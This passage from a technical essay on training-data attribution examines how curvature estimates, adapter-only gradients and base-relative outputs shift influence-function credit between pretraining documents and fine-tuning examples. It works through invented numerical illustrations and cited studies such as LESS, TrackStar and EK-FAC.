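*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides each score by the norm of the training gradient when it traces grammatical knowledge to training sentences. This normalization counters two of the distortions above by scaling down the enlarged gradients of forgotten documents and scaling up the tiny gradients of fitted examples.

Cosine similarity can't correct a gradient that points the wrong way. With only one parameter, the cosine is the sign of the score, so the quiz page gets −1 and the fine-tuning example gets +1. The quiz page no longer looks nine times as influential, but it still looks harmful.

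Scaling up a tiny gradient can also mislead, because its direction may differ from the direction in which the example taught the model. Suppose a fine-tuning answer about Everest taught the model to write in full sentences, and the model now does so reliably. The remaining gradient might come mostly from one rare place name that the model still predicts poorly. Normalisation would then scale that gradient up to full size, and the example's score would depend mostly on the place name.

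Normalisation leaves the effect of format in place as well. LESS already uses cosine similarity and still favoured examples in the target's own format.

### Influence changes during pretraining too

The influence of a training example can change sign even while the training data stays the same, so the quiz's change of sign need not be an artefact of moving to new data. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to match living things to their features. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. While it was learning the first distinction, training on the dog example helped it with the sparrow, because both are animals. When it began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog example started to make it worse on the sparrow.

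Lee and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the network without the dog and tracking the loss on the other examples throughout the run. They also removed examples for only short periods, and found that removal had the largest effect when the estimated influence peaked.

For language models, they used Pythia, a family with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They measured influence by perturbing the parameters around each checkpoint and recording whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together, which avoids inverting the curvature matrix. Opening and closing brackets and similar delimiters had a positive influence on one another very early in training, which turned negative as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text began to grow after about 128 steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell.

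A score from the last checkpoint reflects only the sign of an example's influence at the end of training. Methods that sum influence over the whole run have a different weakness. Lee and colleagues point out that if an example helps early and hurts later, the two contributions can cancel. The total may still be correct, but it doesn't show that the example had an effect.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found that the influence of training examples changed over time, using a measure that needs no query. It defines an example's contribution as how much its update reduces the squared distance between the model's parameters and their values at the end of pretraining. The study applied this measure to 18 Pythia configurations, each with 154 checkpoints. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of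 143,000. Before about step 70,000, only 0 to 1 per cent of examples had updates that mostly moved the model away from its endpoint. Near the end of training, 8 to 10 per cent did.

The type of data among the top contributors also changed, with literature more prominent early on and science and computing more prominent later. Gradient products with the loss on chosen subjects didn't consistently show this pattern, so it doesn't carry over directly to scores for a particular query.

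Measuring distance to the checkpoint at step 140,000 instead of the final one barely changed the ranking of examples (rank correlation 0.997), but much earlier endpoints gave markedly different rankings. The study didn't try a fine-tuned model as the endpoint. That would be a simple way to test whether instruction tuning changes the ranking as little as the last 3,000 steps of pretraining did, or much more.

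### Pretraining and fine-tuning data in one ranking

Few experiments directly compare pretraining examples with fine-tuning examples, because studies at a fine-tuned checkpoint usually score only fine-tuning data. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses fine-tuned OLMo 2 checkpoints with up to 32 billion parameters but scores only instruction conversations.

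An exception is Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. To find out which training data shaped models' stated confidence, they asked models a question and then asked for the probability that the answer was correct. For each of about 4,800 questions, they used a keyword search to retrieve 20 examples from the pretraining data and 20 from later training. In each set, 10 examples matched the question and answer, and 10 matched the request for a probability. They scored all 40 at the Instruct checkpoint by the cosine similarity of gradients with respect to the input embeddings.

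The paper reports that data from later training was more influential for OLMo-7B and OLMo2-7B, while pretraining data was more influential for OLMo2-13B. A uniform shift towards fine-tuning examples would have favoured later training in all three models. However, the OLMo-7B result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that more than half of that model's most influential examples were pretraining documents about confidence.

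Which kind of example scored as more influential also depended on how Xia and colleagues summarised the scores. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential example was usually about confidence, but examples that matched the question had a higher average score. They conclude that looking only at the most influential examples can mislead.

Even if one stage's examples had scored clearly higher, that wouldn't show which stage contributed more. The search retrieved equal numbers of examples from datasets of very different sizes, and the best ten matches among billions of web documents will tend to resemble a question more closely than the best ten among about a million instruction examples. Xia and colleagues also didn't retrain any model without the examples they ranked, so neither stage's scores can be compared with a measured effect.

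## Which data the curvature estimate is fitted to

An influence function multiplies gradients by the inverse curvature, which shrinks a gradient in directions where the data constrain the model and amplifies it where they don't. Researchers have to estimate the curvature from a sample of data. For a model trained in two stages, that sample can come from the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data, which are very different. The choice can change how the scores divide credit between the two stages even if every gradient stays the same.

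### A two-direction illustration

In this invented example, the parameters can move in a factual direction, which affects the height the model gives for Everest, and a stylistic direction, which affects whether it answers in full sentences. The curvature estimated from pretraining data is 1 in the factual direction and 0.01 in the stylistic one, while the curvature estimated from fine-tuning data is 0.1 and 1. The query gradient is (1, 1), so the answer depends equally on both directions. A web document has the gradient (1, 0), a fine-tuning example has (0, 1), and the damping is 0.01.

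If the curvature is fitted to the pretraining data, the document scores 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99, ignoring sign, and the fine-tuning example scores 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50. The table also shows two other choices of data.

| Data used to estimate curvature | Web document | Fine-tuning example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.99 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning data | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| Equal mix | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The fine-tuning example counts for about 50 documents when the curvature is fitted to pretraining data, and about a ninth of a document when it is fitted to fine-tuning data. The bias towards fine-tuning examples here therefore comes entirely from fitting to pretraining data, and fitting to fine-tuning data reverses it.

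Few web pages depend on the stylistic direction, so pretraining curvature is very low along it, as if the model could move that way almost freely. But the other fine-tuning examples constrained that direction, limiting how far any one of them could push the model. If each example is scored with the curvature of its own stage, as in SOURCE, the fine-tuning example and the pretraining document both score 0.99 before adjusting for retention and dataset size. Relative to 0.99, pretraining curvature overstates the fine-tuning example's score fiftyfold, and fine-tuning curvature overstates the document's ninefold.

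The equal mix gives a similar balance only because the numbers in this example are nearly symmetrical. Sampling proportionally from all the training data wouldn't produce that balance. OLMo-2 has 1,800 pretraining documents for every later example, so the fine-tuning data would barely affect the estimate, and the fine-tuning example would still score about 49.

The direction of the bias also depends on where the gradients point. In the earlier one-direction example, fine-tuning curvature favoured fine-tuning examples because fine-tuning had the higher curvature in the only direction. A document that pushed the model in the stylistic direction would score 50 under pretraining curvature, the same score as the fine-tuning example.

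### How the data enter EK-FAC

Most of the large-scale studies in this area estimate curvature with EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues describe how to fit it to a language model:

1. Run a sample of text through the model. At each position, draw a token from the model's own predictions and compute the gradient of its log-probability.
2. For each layer, record the inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ at the outputs. Average their products with themselves to get two matrices, $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$.
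3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each pair, one from $A$ and one from $S$, defines a direction $q_i$ in the layer's weights.
4. Run text through the model again, project each sequence's gradient onto every $q_i$, and average the squares. The result, $\Lambda_i$, is the corrected eigenvalue, which serves as the curvature in that direction.

To compute a score, one expresses the query gradient in these directions, divides each component by $\Lambda_i + \lambda$, and takes the dot product with the example gradient.

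K-FAC, the older method, stops after step 3 and multiplies the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$ to get the curvature. This is exact only if a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that the resulting values can be inaccurate. In step 4, EK-FAC replaces them with measured values. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, EK-FAC still stores only about 350 million numbers, whereas the full curvature matrix would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries.

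The sample of text determines the inputs and gradients in steps 1 and 2, and therefore the directions in step 3. It also determines the curvature along them in step 4. Since $\Lambda_i$ is an average squared gradient, dividing by it discounts whatever is typical of the sample. The bias in the two-direction example should therefore be a general tendency, because gradients from different web pages will tend to be large in the same directions, and a fit to web pages shrinks those directions most.

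The curvature estimate also depends on the checkpoint, because the tokens are sampled from the model. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, it will nearly always sample that token, and the gradient will be close to zero. The loss on a memorised fine-tuning set can therefore look flat at the fine-tuned checkpoint, even though the examples constrained the model strongly while it was learning them. So fitting the curvature to fine-tuning data may not reproduce the curvature that applied during fine-tuning.

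When the curvature is fitted to a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data, sequence length affects how much each contributes. Grosse and colleagues add up the gradients of all the tokens in a sequence before squaring. Doubling a sequence's length therefore doubles its contribution if the tokens' gradients are independent, and quadruples it if they are identical. A sample with equal numbers of long web documents and short answers could produce a curvature estimate that mostly reflects the documents.

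### What damping changes

Damping limits how much a flat direction can be amplified, so it also limits how much the choice of data matters. This table shows how many documents one fine-tuning example is worth in the two-direction example.

| Damping | Pretraining curvature | Fine-tuning curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.92 |

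With very heavy damping, the choice of data hardly matters because the score is close to a plain gradient product, as in Bao and colleagues' fact-tracing experiment. Heavy damping removes curvature as a source of bias, along with any useful information the curvature contained, but it doesn't make the division of credit correct.

The damping may also depend on the data. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average corrected eigenvalue in each layer. Under this rule, switching from long documents to short answers could lower the damping as well as change the curvature. A study that compares two data sources should therefore report the damping for each or hold it fixed.

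### Pretraining curvature at an instruction-tuned checkpoint

Ruis and colleagues took their curvature from the base model, as did Matlin and colleagues. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) instead fitted EK-FAC to pretraining documents at an instruction-tuned checkpoint, OLMo2-7B-Instruct. They were studying benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test material during training, and chose the Instruct model because the base model couldn't follow their questions well enough.

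They picked 40 scientific papers from the model's training data and prepared two questions about each. One was a fill-in-the-blank exercise on the abstract, and the other was a multi-step problem that a language model had generated from the paper. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer.

| Rank of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank question | Generated problem |
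|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| In the top three | 100% | 25% |

The curvature estimate also came from 10,000 documents, spread evenly across the pretraining data. The study justifies this sample size by citing evidence from Ruis and colleagues that scores barely change when the curvature comes from a subset of documents. That evidence is a good reason to use fewer documents of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether instruction examples can replace them.

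The fill-in-the-blank results suggest that pretraining curvature at a fine-tuned checkpoint can work for ranking pretraining documents, at least when the question repeats most of the source's wording. The study scored no fine-tuning examples. If it had added some to the 10,000 documents, the curvature would probably have amplified their gradients in directions that web pages rarely use, such as those for the chat template. The merged ranking could have favoured fine-tuning examples even if they had contributed little.

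### TrackStar's mixed curvature

The clearest evidence that the choice of data matters comes from a model trained in one stage. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues developed TrackStar, a method for searching an entire pretraining set, and used it to trace facts in an 8-billion-parameter model they had pretrained on 365 million web passages.

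TrackStar scales each gradient by statistics from the optimiser, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to unit length. The score is the dot product of two gradients processed this way. TrackStar estimates curvature by averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself, using gradients computed from the actual tokens instead of sampled ones.

Chang and colleagues found that curvature from the training examples alone left a problem. Their queries shared templates, such as "X was born in the city of:", and the top results often imitated the template without containing the fact. They therefore mixed in curvature from the queries:

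$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{train}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the mixing weight, not the damping. $R_{\text{eval}}$ is fitted to the queries and $R_{\text{train}}$ to the texts to be ranked. Every query contains a template, so the template's directions have high curvature in $R_{\text{eval}}$, and multiplying by the inverse shrinks them. Using $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone would amplify directions that are rare among the queries too much, and with few queries the matrix may not be invertible.

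Chang and colleagues chose the weight so that the mix would shrink roughly the 1,000 strongest directions in the queries. They needed a weight of 0.90 when ranking Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 when ranking web passages, which are longer and have larger gradients. The nominal proportions of a mix are therefore a poor guide to which data dominate it.

They tested the choice by ranking 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for 5,415 facts. Mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a sentence that states the fact always comes first, and 0.5 if the first such sentence always comes second. The last column shows how much one training step on a retrieved sentence raised the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top ten sentences.

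| Curvature | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the optimiser's scaling | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| From the ranked sentences | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| Mixed with curvature from the queries | 0.365 | 0.90 |

The last two rows use the same model and the same gradients before the curvature correction, so only the data used to estimate the curvature differ. Mixing in the queries made the method considerably better at finding sentences that state the fact, but only slightly better at finding ones that change the model's answer. Quirke and colleagues also found that TrackStar predicted the results of retraining GPT-2 less well than EK-FAC (linear datamodeling scores of 0.184 and 0.257). They consider this consistent with TrackStar's compression of the gradients, so it isn't clear evidence against the mixed curvature estimate.

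For a fine-tuned assistant, the same technique might reduce the advantage that fine-tuning examples get from sharing the query's format. If every query uses the chat template, curvature from the queries would down-weight the template's directions. Matlin and colleagues used a similar mix, but they scored no fine-tuning examples, so their results can't show whether this works.

Chang and colleagues say that deciding which directions to shrink is somewhat subjective, and that any set of examples could define them. This is reasonable in a search tool, where the user wants facts and not templates. In a cross-stage comparison, it is also a conceptual problem, because the researcher's view of what counts as mere format would partly determine how much credit fine-tuning gets.

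The optimiser's scaling can introduce a similar bias unnoticed, even when the score uses no explicit curvature matrix. The scaling divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size in recent training steps, which is a crude curvature correction. In Chang and colleagues' model, those typical sizes came from pretraining. At the end of fine-tuning they would come mostly from fine-tuning data, so they could bias the score towards one stage.

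### More accurate inversion

EK-FAC is only an approximation. Bao and colleagues compared it with a slow iterative solver on a very small language model. EK-FAC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the solver's, compared with 0.22 for plain gradient products. A more accurate inverse might also correct the division of credit between pretraining and fine-tuning.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) presents ASTRA, a method that starts from EK-FAC's estimate and improves it step by step. Ordinary iterative solvers converge quickly in steep directions but can need thousands of steps in flat ones. ASTRA uses EK-FAC to rescale the steps, so a few hundred are usually enough.

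ASTRA often improved influence functions substantially, with linear datamodeling scores of around 0.5 in many settings. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, scores averaged over several models reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. On two small image datasets, Wang and colleagues found that using only the steep directions made the scores much worse. Flat directions evidently contain information about influence, so heavy damping is a poor remedy for a mismatch between the curvature and the scored data.

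The bias remains in the two-direction example even though its curvature is inverted exactly. A more accurate solver can even increase the bias. Wang and colleagues show that stopping an ordinary solver after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. With pretraining curvature, the fine-tuning example scores about 9 after 20 steps of size 0.5, and 50 when the solver runs to the end. Its score under its own curvature is 0.99, so running the solver to the end increases the error.

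Accurate inversion is still worthwhile once the curvature is estimated from the right data. Wang and colleagues tested only this case. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, estimated the curvature from that text and scored only that text. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) also examines whether more faithful curvature improves influence scores, and which of K-FAC's approximations do the most harm. This work can improve the estimate for a given dataset, but it can't determine which dataset to use.

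### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies compares pretraining and fine-tuning examples under curvature from each stage while holding the gradients fixed. Bao and colleagues come closest. Ignoring sign, their two-stage formula is

$$\nabla f(\theta_F)^\top (H_F + \alpha I)^{-1} H_B^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta_B),$$

where $H_B$ is the pretraining curvature at the base model, $H_F$ is the fine-tuning curvature at the fine-tuned model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of an assumed penalty for moving away from the base model. The pretraining curvature rescales the document's push, and the fine-tuning curvature then reduces it in directions that fine-tuning constrains. However, when they compared this with a single-stage score, the document gradients changed along with the curvature, and they ranked only sentences from pretraining.

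Their formula also leaves out a constant factor of $\alpha$ because it doesn't affect the ranking of documents, but it would matter when comparing scores across stages. They set $\alpha$ to at most 0.0001, so omitting it makes every document's score at least 10,000 times too large relative to a fine-tuning example scored without that factor.

A cleaner test would take all gradients from one checkpoint, fit EK-FAC separately to web documents, instruction examples and a mix of both, and compare each stage's share of the credit for the same queries, with and without equal damping. This needn't take much more compute than a single set of scores, because the inverse curvature can be applied to the query gradient alone, and all three estimates can then use the same document and fine-tuning gradients. The test would show how much the choice of data changes the division of credit in a real model,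 though only retraining could show which division is closest to the truth.

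## Scoring only the adapter's parameters

Curvature rescales each direction of a gradient by a different amount, but scoring only an adapter's parameters discards most directions altogether. Researchers score only the adapter mainly to save compute and storage. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) attached an adapter with 135 million parameters to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so each example's gradient had about 50 times fewer entries. The choice also seems natural for a model fine-tuned through an adapter, because fine-tuning changed only the adapter. But pretraining never changed the adapter, so it's unclear what an adapter score means for a pretraining document.

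### What remains of the gradient

With LoRA, the frozen weight matrix $W_0$ and the adapter's two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, give a layer's total weight:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

In an adapter of rank $r$, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix $W$. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two factors are

$$\nabla_B L = G A^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = B^\top G.$$

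Over all the weights, the gradient product of a query $q$ and an example $z$ is $\langle G_q, G_z\rangle$, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Over the adapter it is

$$\langle G_q A^\top,\, G_z A^\top\rangle + \langle B^\top G_q,\, B^\top G_z\rangle.$$

The first term keeps only the part of each gradient that acts on inputs along the rows of $A$, and the second keeps only the part that affects outputs along the columns of $B$. Any part of the gradient outside both drops out of the score. The Llama 2 attention matrices have 4,096 input directions, and the rank-128 adapter in LESS covers 128 of them, or about 3 per cent.

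The directions the adapter covers depend on its training. Standard LoRA starts with a random $A$ and with $B = 0$, so the second term is zero at first. As a result, when Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked an untrained adapter's parameters by gradient size in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, the top 10 per cent all belonged to $B$. They note that this doesn't apply to variants such as PiSSA, which start with a nonzero $B$. In standard LoRA, the first term starts as a random projection of the gradients. Averaged over many random choices of $A$, it is proportional to the score over all the weights, so an untrained adapter makes scores noisier without favouring either stage.

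Training changes this because each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of $GA^\top$ to $B$, where $G$ is computed on fine-tuning data. The columns of $B$ are therefore sums of fine-tuning gradients, and the rows of $A$ shift towards the inputs that fine-tuning examples produce. As the adapter learns, the score depends more on directions that came from the fine-tuning data.

### A two-by-two illustration

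In this invented example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its adapter has rank 1. $A$ is the row $(1, 0)$, $B$ is the column $(1, 0)$, and the query gradient is the identity matrix. The fine-tuning example's gradient is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, and the pretraining document's gradient is $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$.

| | All weights | Trained adapter | Same $A$, with $B = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
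| Fine-tuning example | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pretraining document | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two have equal influence when measured over all the weights, but the document's influence drops to zero when measured over the adapter alone. With $B = 0$ and $A = (0, 1)$, the scores would be 0 and 1 instead, so an untrained adapter adds noise rather than a consistent bias.

The document changed $W_0$, which fine-tuning left alone. To a first approximation, the adapter couldn't cancel that change either, because small changes to $A$ and $B$ don't move the total weight in that direction. So the document scores zero even though its retention factor is one.

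Cosine normalisation makes the result harder to predict. If the document's gradient were $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, its product with the query over the adapter would be 0.2, a tenth of the fine-tuning example's. But both would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the query, even though only 1 per cent of the document's squared gradient norm lies in the adapter's directions. Normalisation can therefore hide the imbalance by scoring the document on a small and possibly unrepresentative part of its gradient.

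The adapter score also depends on how the same product $BA$ is split between $A$ and $B$. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $BA$, and so every output of the model, unchanged. But it doubles the gradient for $A$ and halves the gradient for $B$, which raises the fine-tuning example's score from 2 to 4.25. The rescaling can also change rankings: if one example scores 3 entirely through $B$ and another scores 2 entirely through $A$, their scores become 0.75 and 8.

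*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that such rescalings can produce any ranking of a model's components by gradient size. In one test, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but removing the attention heads with the smallest gradients left one with 51 per cent accuracy and the other with 95 per cent. Kim tested pruning and similar decisions, not data attribution, but the same algebra applies to both. Inverse curvature fitted to the same factors cancels the rescaling, except for the effect of damping, but a plain gradient product does not.

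### A different event from pretraining

The adapter didn't exist when the optimiser used a web page in pretraining, so the page's score can't measure the effect of that use, even if the page's gradient lay entirely within the adapter's directions. The score again measures sensitivity, in this case how adding the page to the fine-tuning set would affect the model if only the adapter could change.

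Taking the document's gradient from the base model, as the mixed design does, doesn't solve this problem. The base model has no adapter, and attaching a new one with $B = 0$ would give a zero gradient for $A$ on every document.

A better approach would score pretraining documents using $W_0$ and fine-tuning examples using the adapter. Frozen weights still have gradients, so the document and query gradients for $W_0$ can be computed. Both scores would then estimate a change in the same output, though comparing them would still require the right curvature, retention and dataset sizes.

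### Ranking fine-tuning examples

The objection doesn't apply when all the scored data comes from adapter fine-tuning. The adapter then holds exactly the parameters that the examples changed, and a gradient over all the weights would include changes that training could not have made. Even the fine-tuning example's score of 2 in the illustration is then correct, because a gradient step changes the total weight through both $A$ and $B$, and so changes the output twice as much as a step on $W$ with the same learning rate would. EleutherAI's harmful-advice study used adapter gradients in this way.

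*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with known answers. The researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B through rank-64 adapters on documents that state invented facts, so that no pretraining document could be the source. In one task, made-up functions always returned a fixed made-up token. A harder version included an equal number of distractors that imitated the wording of the queries. A third task taught rules for sorting objects into two queues. The scores used only the 129.9 million adapter parameters.

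Standard scoring gave poor results, which Yu and colleagues traced to two causes unrelated to the adapter. First, gradients shrink on well-fitted text, because the usual loss multiplies a token's gradient by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. They removed this factor by using the token's log-odds instead of its log-probability. Second, averaging over a whole document dilutes the contribution of the few tokens that state the fact, so they averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens.

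The table shows the average share of a fact's documents that each method found. If $N$ documents state a fact, a document counts as found when the method ranks it in the top $N$.

| Task | Gradient product, standard | Gradient product, revised | EK-FAC, standard | EK-FAC, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented functions | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Invented functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
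| Sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

For the invented functions, the adapter's gradients were enough to find nearly every source document, even though the scores left out the new tokens' embeddings, which fine-tuning had also trained. For the sorting rules, a simple keyword search found all the right documents, but adapter gradients didn't suffice, at least with these methods.

### LESS and its successors

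LESS, the best-known recipe based on adapter gradients, selects instruction data for a target task in three steps:

1. Train an adapter on a random 5 per cent of the candidate data for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's adapter gradient, convert it into the update that the Adam optimiser would make, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
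3. Average the gradients of a few examples of the target task, rank the candidates by cosine similarity to that average, summed over the checkpoints, and keep the top 5 per cent.

An adapter score suits this use because the question here is what would happen if someone added an example to the fine-tuning set. The table shows Llama 2's average accuracy on three benchmarks after training on the selected data.

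| How the 5 per cent was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| Gradients from the base model, without step 1 | 46.2 |
| Adapter gradients, one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Adapter gradients, four checkpoints | 49.3 |

Using one checkpoint lost about half of the improvement over random selection. Full gradients from the untuned model gave almost no improvement. That result isn't clear evidence that adapter gradients are better than full ones, because the comparison also changed the checkpoint and used plain gradients, as the Adam statistics weren't available. Using plain gradients probably matters little, since switching to them from Adam updates lowered performance by only 0.8 points in another of the paper's experiments. The change of checkpoint remains a plausible explanation, since Xia and Malladi's team found that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction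 tuning and much less later.

Later methods mostly try to make this recipe faster. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes cosine similarities between adapter gradients at a single checkpoint, then trains a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings. The encoder scores examples 35 times faster than computing gradients on the target model, but it inherits any flaws in the adapter scores it learned from. It also generalises poorly. An encoder trained on instruction data produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.60 with the gradient rankings on similar data, but only 0.06 on web text. The low correlation reflects the encoder's errors and doesn't show that adapter scores themselves fail on web text.

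*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces IProX, which follows the selection procedure of LESS but uses full fine-tuning instead of an adapter. It computes the gradients on a compressed copy of the model in which two thin matrices replace each large one. The gradients of these thin matrices have the same form as an adapter's, but IProX chooses the matrices to preserve influence scores, whereas fine-tuning determines an adapter's matrices. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, data selected with a 2.5-billion-parameter copy gave an average score of 48.97, compared with 49.05 for data selected with the full model. So low rank alone doesn't necessarily make a ranking of fine-tuning data unreliable.

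### Adapter scores against full-parameter scores

None of these papers reports a clean comparison of adapter-only and full-parameter scores. Kachler and colleagues come closest when they say they left IProX out of their experiments because its full-gradient influences tracked the adapter influences too poorly, but they give no figure. IProX is also a compressed approximation, so the compression could have caused the disagreement, and nobody retrained a model to see which ranking was right.

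Another approach is to build an adapter from a model that has already been fully fine-tuned. *DataInf*, an influence method designed for adapters, doesn't have the same guarantees when applied directly to such a model. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) therefore subtracts the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and approximates the difference with a rank-4 adapter. This keeps the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights most and discards the rest. The approximation is rough but reasonable for scoring fine-tuning data, but using it to score pretraining documents would be the most direct way to bias the scores towards fine-tuning.

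### Milder restrictions

Other shortcuts leave out parameters that both stages trained, so they are less likely to favour one stage. Grosse and colleagues scored only the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. In a fully fine-tuned model, both pretraining and fine-tuning changed these layers. Scoring only them would distort the division of credit only if a larger share of one stage's effect were elsewhere, such as in the attention layers. That is possible, but it isn't obvious in advance which stage would get too much credit.

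The choice of layers can still affect accuracy. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion with an adapter, split the adapter's parameters into 128 groups and scored the training images with each group alone. Some groups predicted the effects of retraining well, while others, especially in shallow blocks, contributed very little. Similarly, *More RLHF, More Trust?* found that leaving out the first half of the layers barely changed its results for two language models with about 7 billion parameters. Both papers scored only fine-tuning data, and early layers might matter more for pretraining documents.

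Shared chat-template markers can make an instruction example resemble the query through the embedding tables, so leaving these tables out may even reduce this bias. Kachler and colleagues exclude the tables as noisy, and IProX freezes them. Leaving them out can't remove the whole advantage of a shared format, because *Form Over Content* measured that advantage with the tables already excluded.

Random projection compresses each gradient by mixing all its entries, regardless of which stage the example came from. It preserves gradient products on average, so its errors are mostly noise, which is small when there are enough dimensions. Kachler and colleagues compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and found that the resulting rankings for individual queries had a correlation of 0.95 with the uncompressed rankings. *LoRIF* (2026) uses projected gradients to score fine-tuning data for models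 with up to 70 billion parameters. But with too few dimensions, the noise can hide most of the signal. On the invented functions, Yu and colleagues' implementation of TRAK found 36 per cent of the right documents with 4,000 dimensions and 76 per cent with 126,976.

Noise can still distort a merged ranking, because pretraining documents greatly outnumber fine-tuning examples. If random errors of similar size dominated the scores, pretraining documents would take nearly all the top places by chance. A heavily compressed score over all the weights could therefore push fine-tuning examples down the list, while an adapter score could push them up by discarding the documents' directions.

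## Measuring outputs relative to the base model

The scores so far are for an output of one model, usually the log-probability of the fine-tuned model's response. Someone who wants to know what fine-tuning did may care more about how that response differs from the base model's. Subtracting the base model's value from the output function seems a simple way to isolate this difference. Whether this changes any scores depends on whether the base model is treated as fixed.

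### With the base model fixed

Let $h(\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a response. The base-relative log-probability is

$$r = h(\theta_F) - h(\theta_B).$$

If the fine-tuned model gives the Everest answer a log-probability of −1.2 and the base model gives it −4.0, then $r$ is 2.8.

A single-checkpoint score uses the gradient of the output function with respect to the fine-tuned parameters $\theta_F$. If the base model is fixed, $h(\theta_B)$ is a constant, so its gradient is zero:

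$$\nabla_{\theta_F}\, r = \nabla h(\theta_F).$$

An influence score depends on the output function only through this gradient, so every score stays the same. This holds for pretraining documents and fine-tuning examples, with or without curvature, and for adapters as well as full models. It also holds when we measure influence by fine-tuning again from the same base model. If leaving out an instruction example lowers the answer's log-probability from −1.2 to −1.3, $r$ also falls by 0.1, from 2.8 to 2.7.

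Subtracting the base model's log-probability and recomputing the scores therefore does not remove pretraining's contribution. The subtraction cannot change the ranking, so an unchanged ranking is not evidence that the scores are robust.

### With the base model dependent on its data

Removing a web page from pretraining would change the base model too. If $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on a training example, then

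$$\frac{dr}{d\epsilon} = \nabla h(\theta_F)^\top \frac{d\theta_F}{d\epsilon} - \nabla h(\theta_B)^\top \frac{d\theta_B}{d\epsilon}.$$

For a fine-tuning example the last term is zero, because the base model was finished before the optimiser used the example. Its score is the same as before. For a pretraining document, the score is its effect on the fine-tuned output minus its effect on the base output. Writing $T$ for the matrix that carries a small change in the base model through fine-tuning, this becomes

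$$\frac{dr}{d\epsilon} = \big(T^\top \nabla h(\theta_F) - \nabla h(\theta_B)\big)^\top \frac{d\theta_B}{d\epsilon}.$$

If fine-tuning preserves the change and the two query gradients are similar, the document's score is close to zero. The table gives invented effects on the Everest answer. The first two pages come from the earlier ranking example and have retention factors of 90 and 5 per cent.

| Training example | Effect on base output | Effect on fine-tuned output | Base-relative score |
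|---|---|---|---|
| Page that teaches a fact | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Page that teaches a habit of phrasing | +3.0 | +0.15 | −2.85 |
| Page that makes fine-tuning more effective | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Instruction example | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

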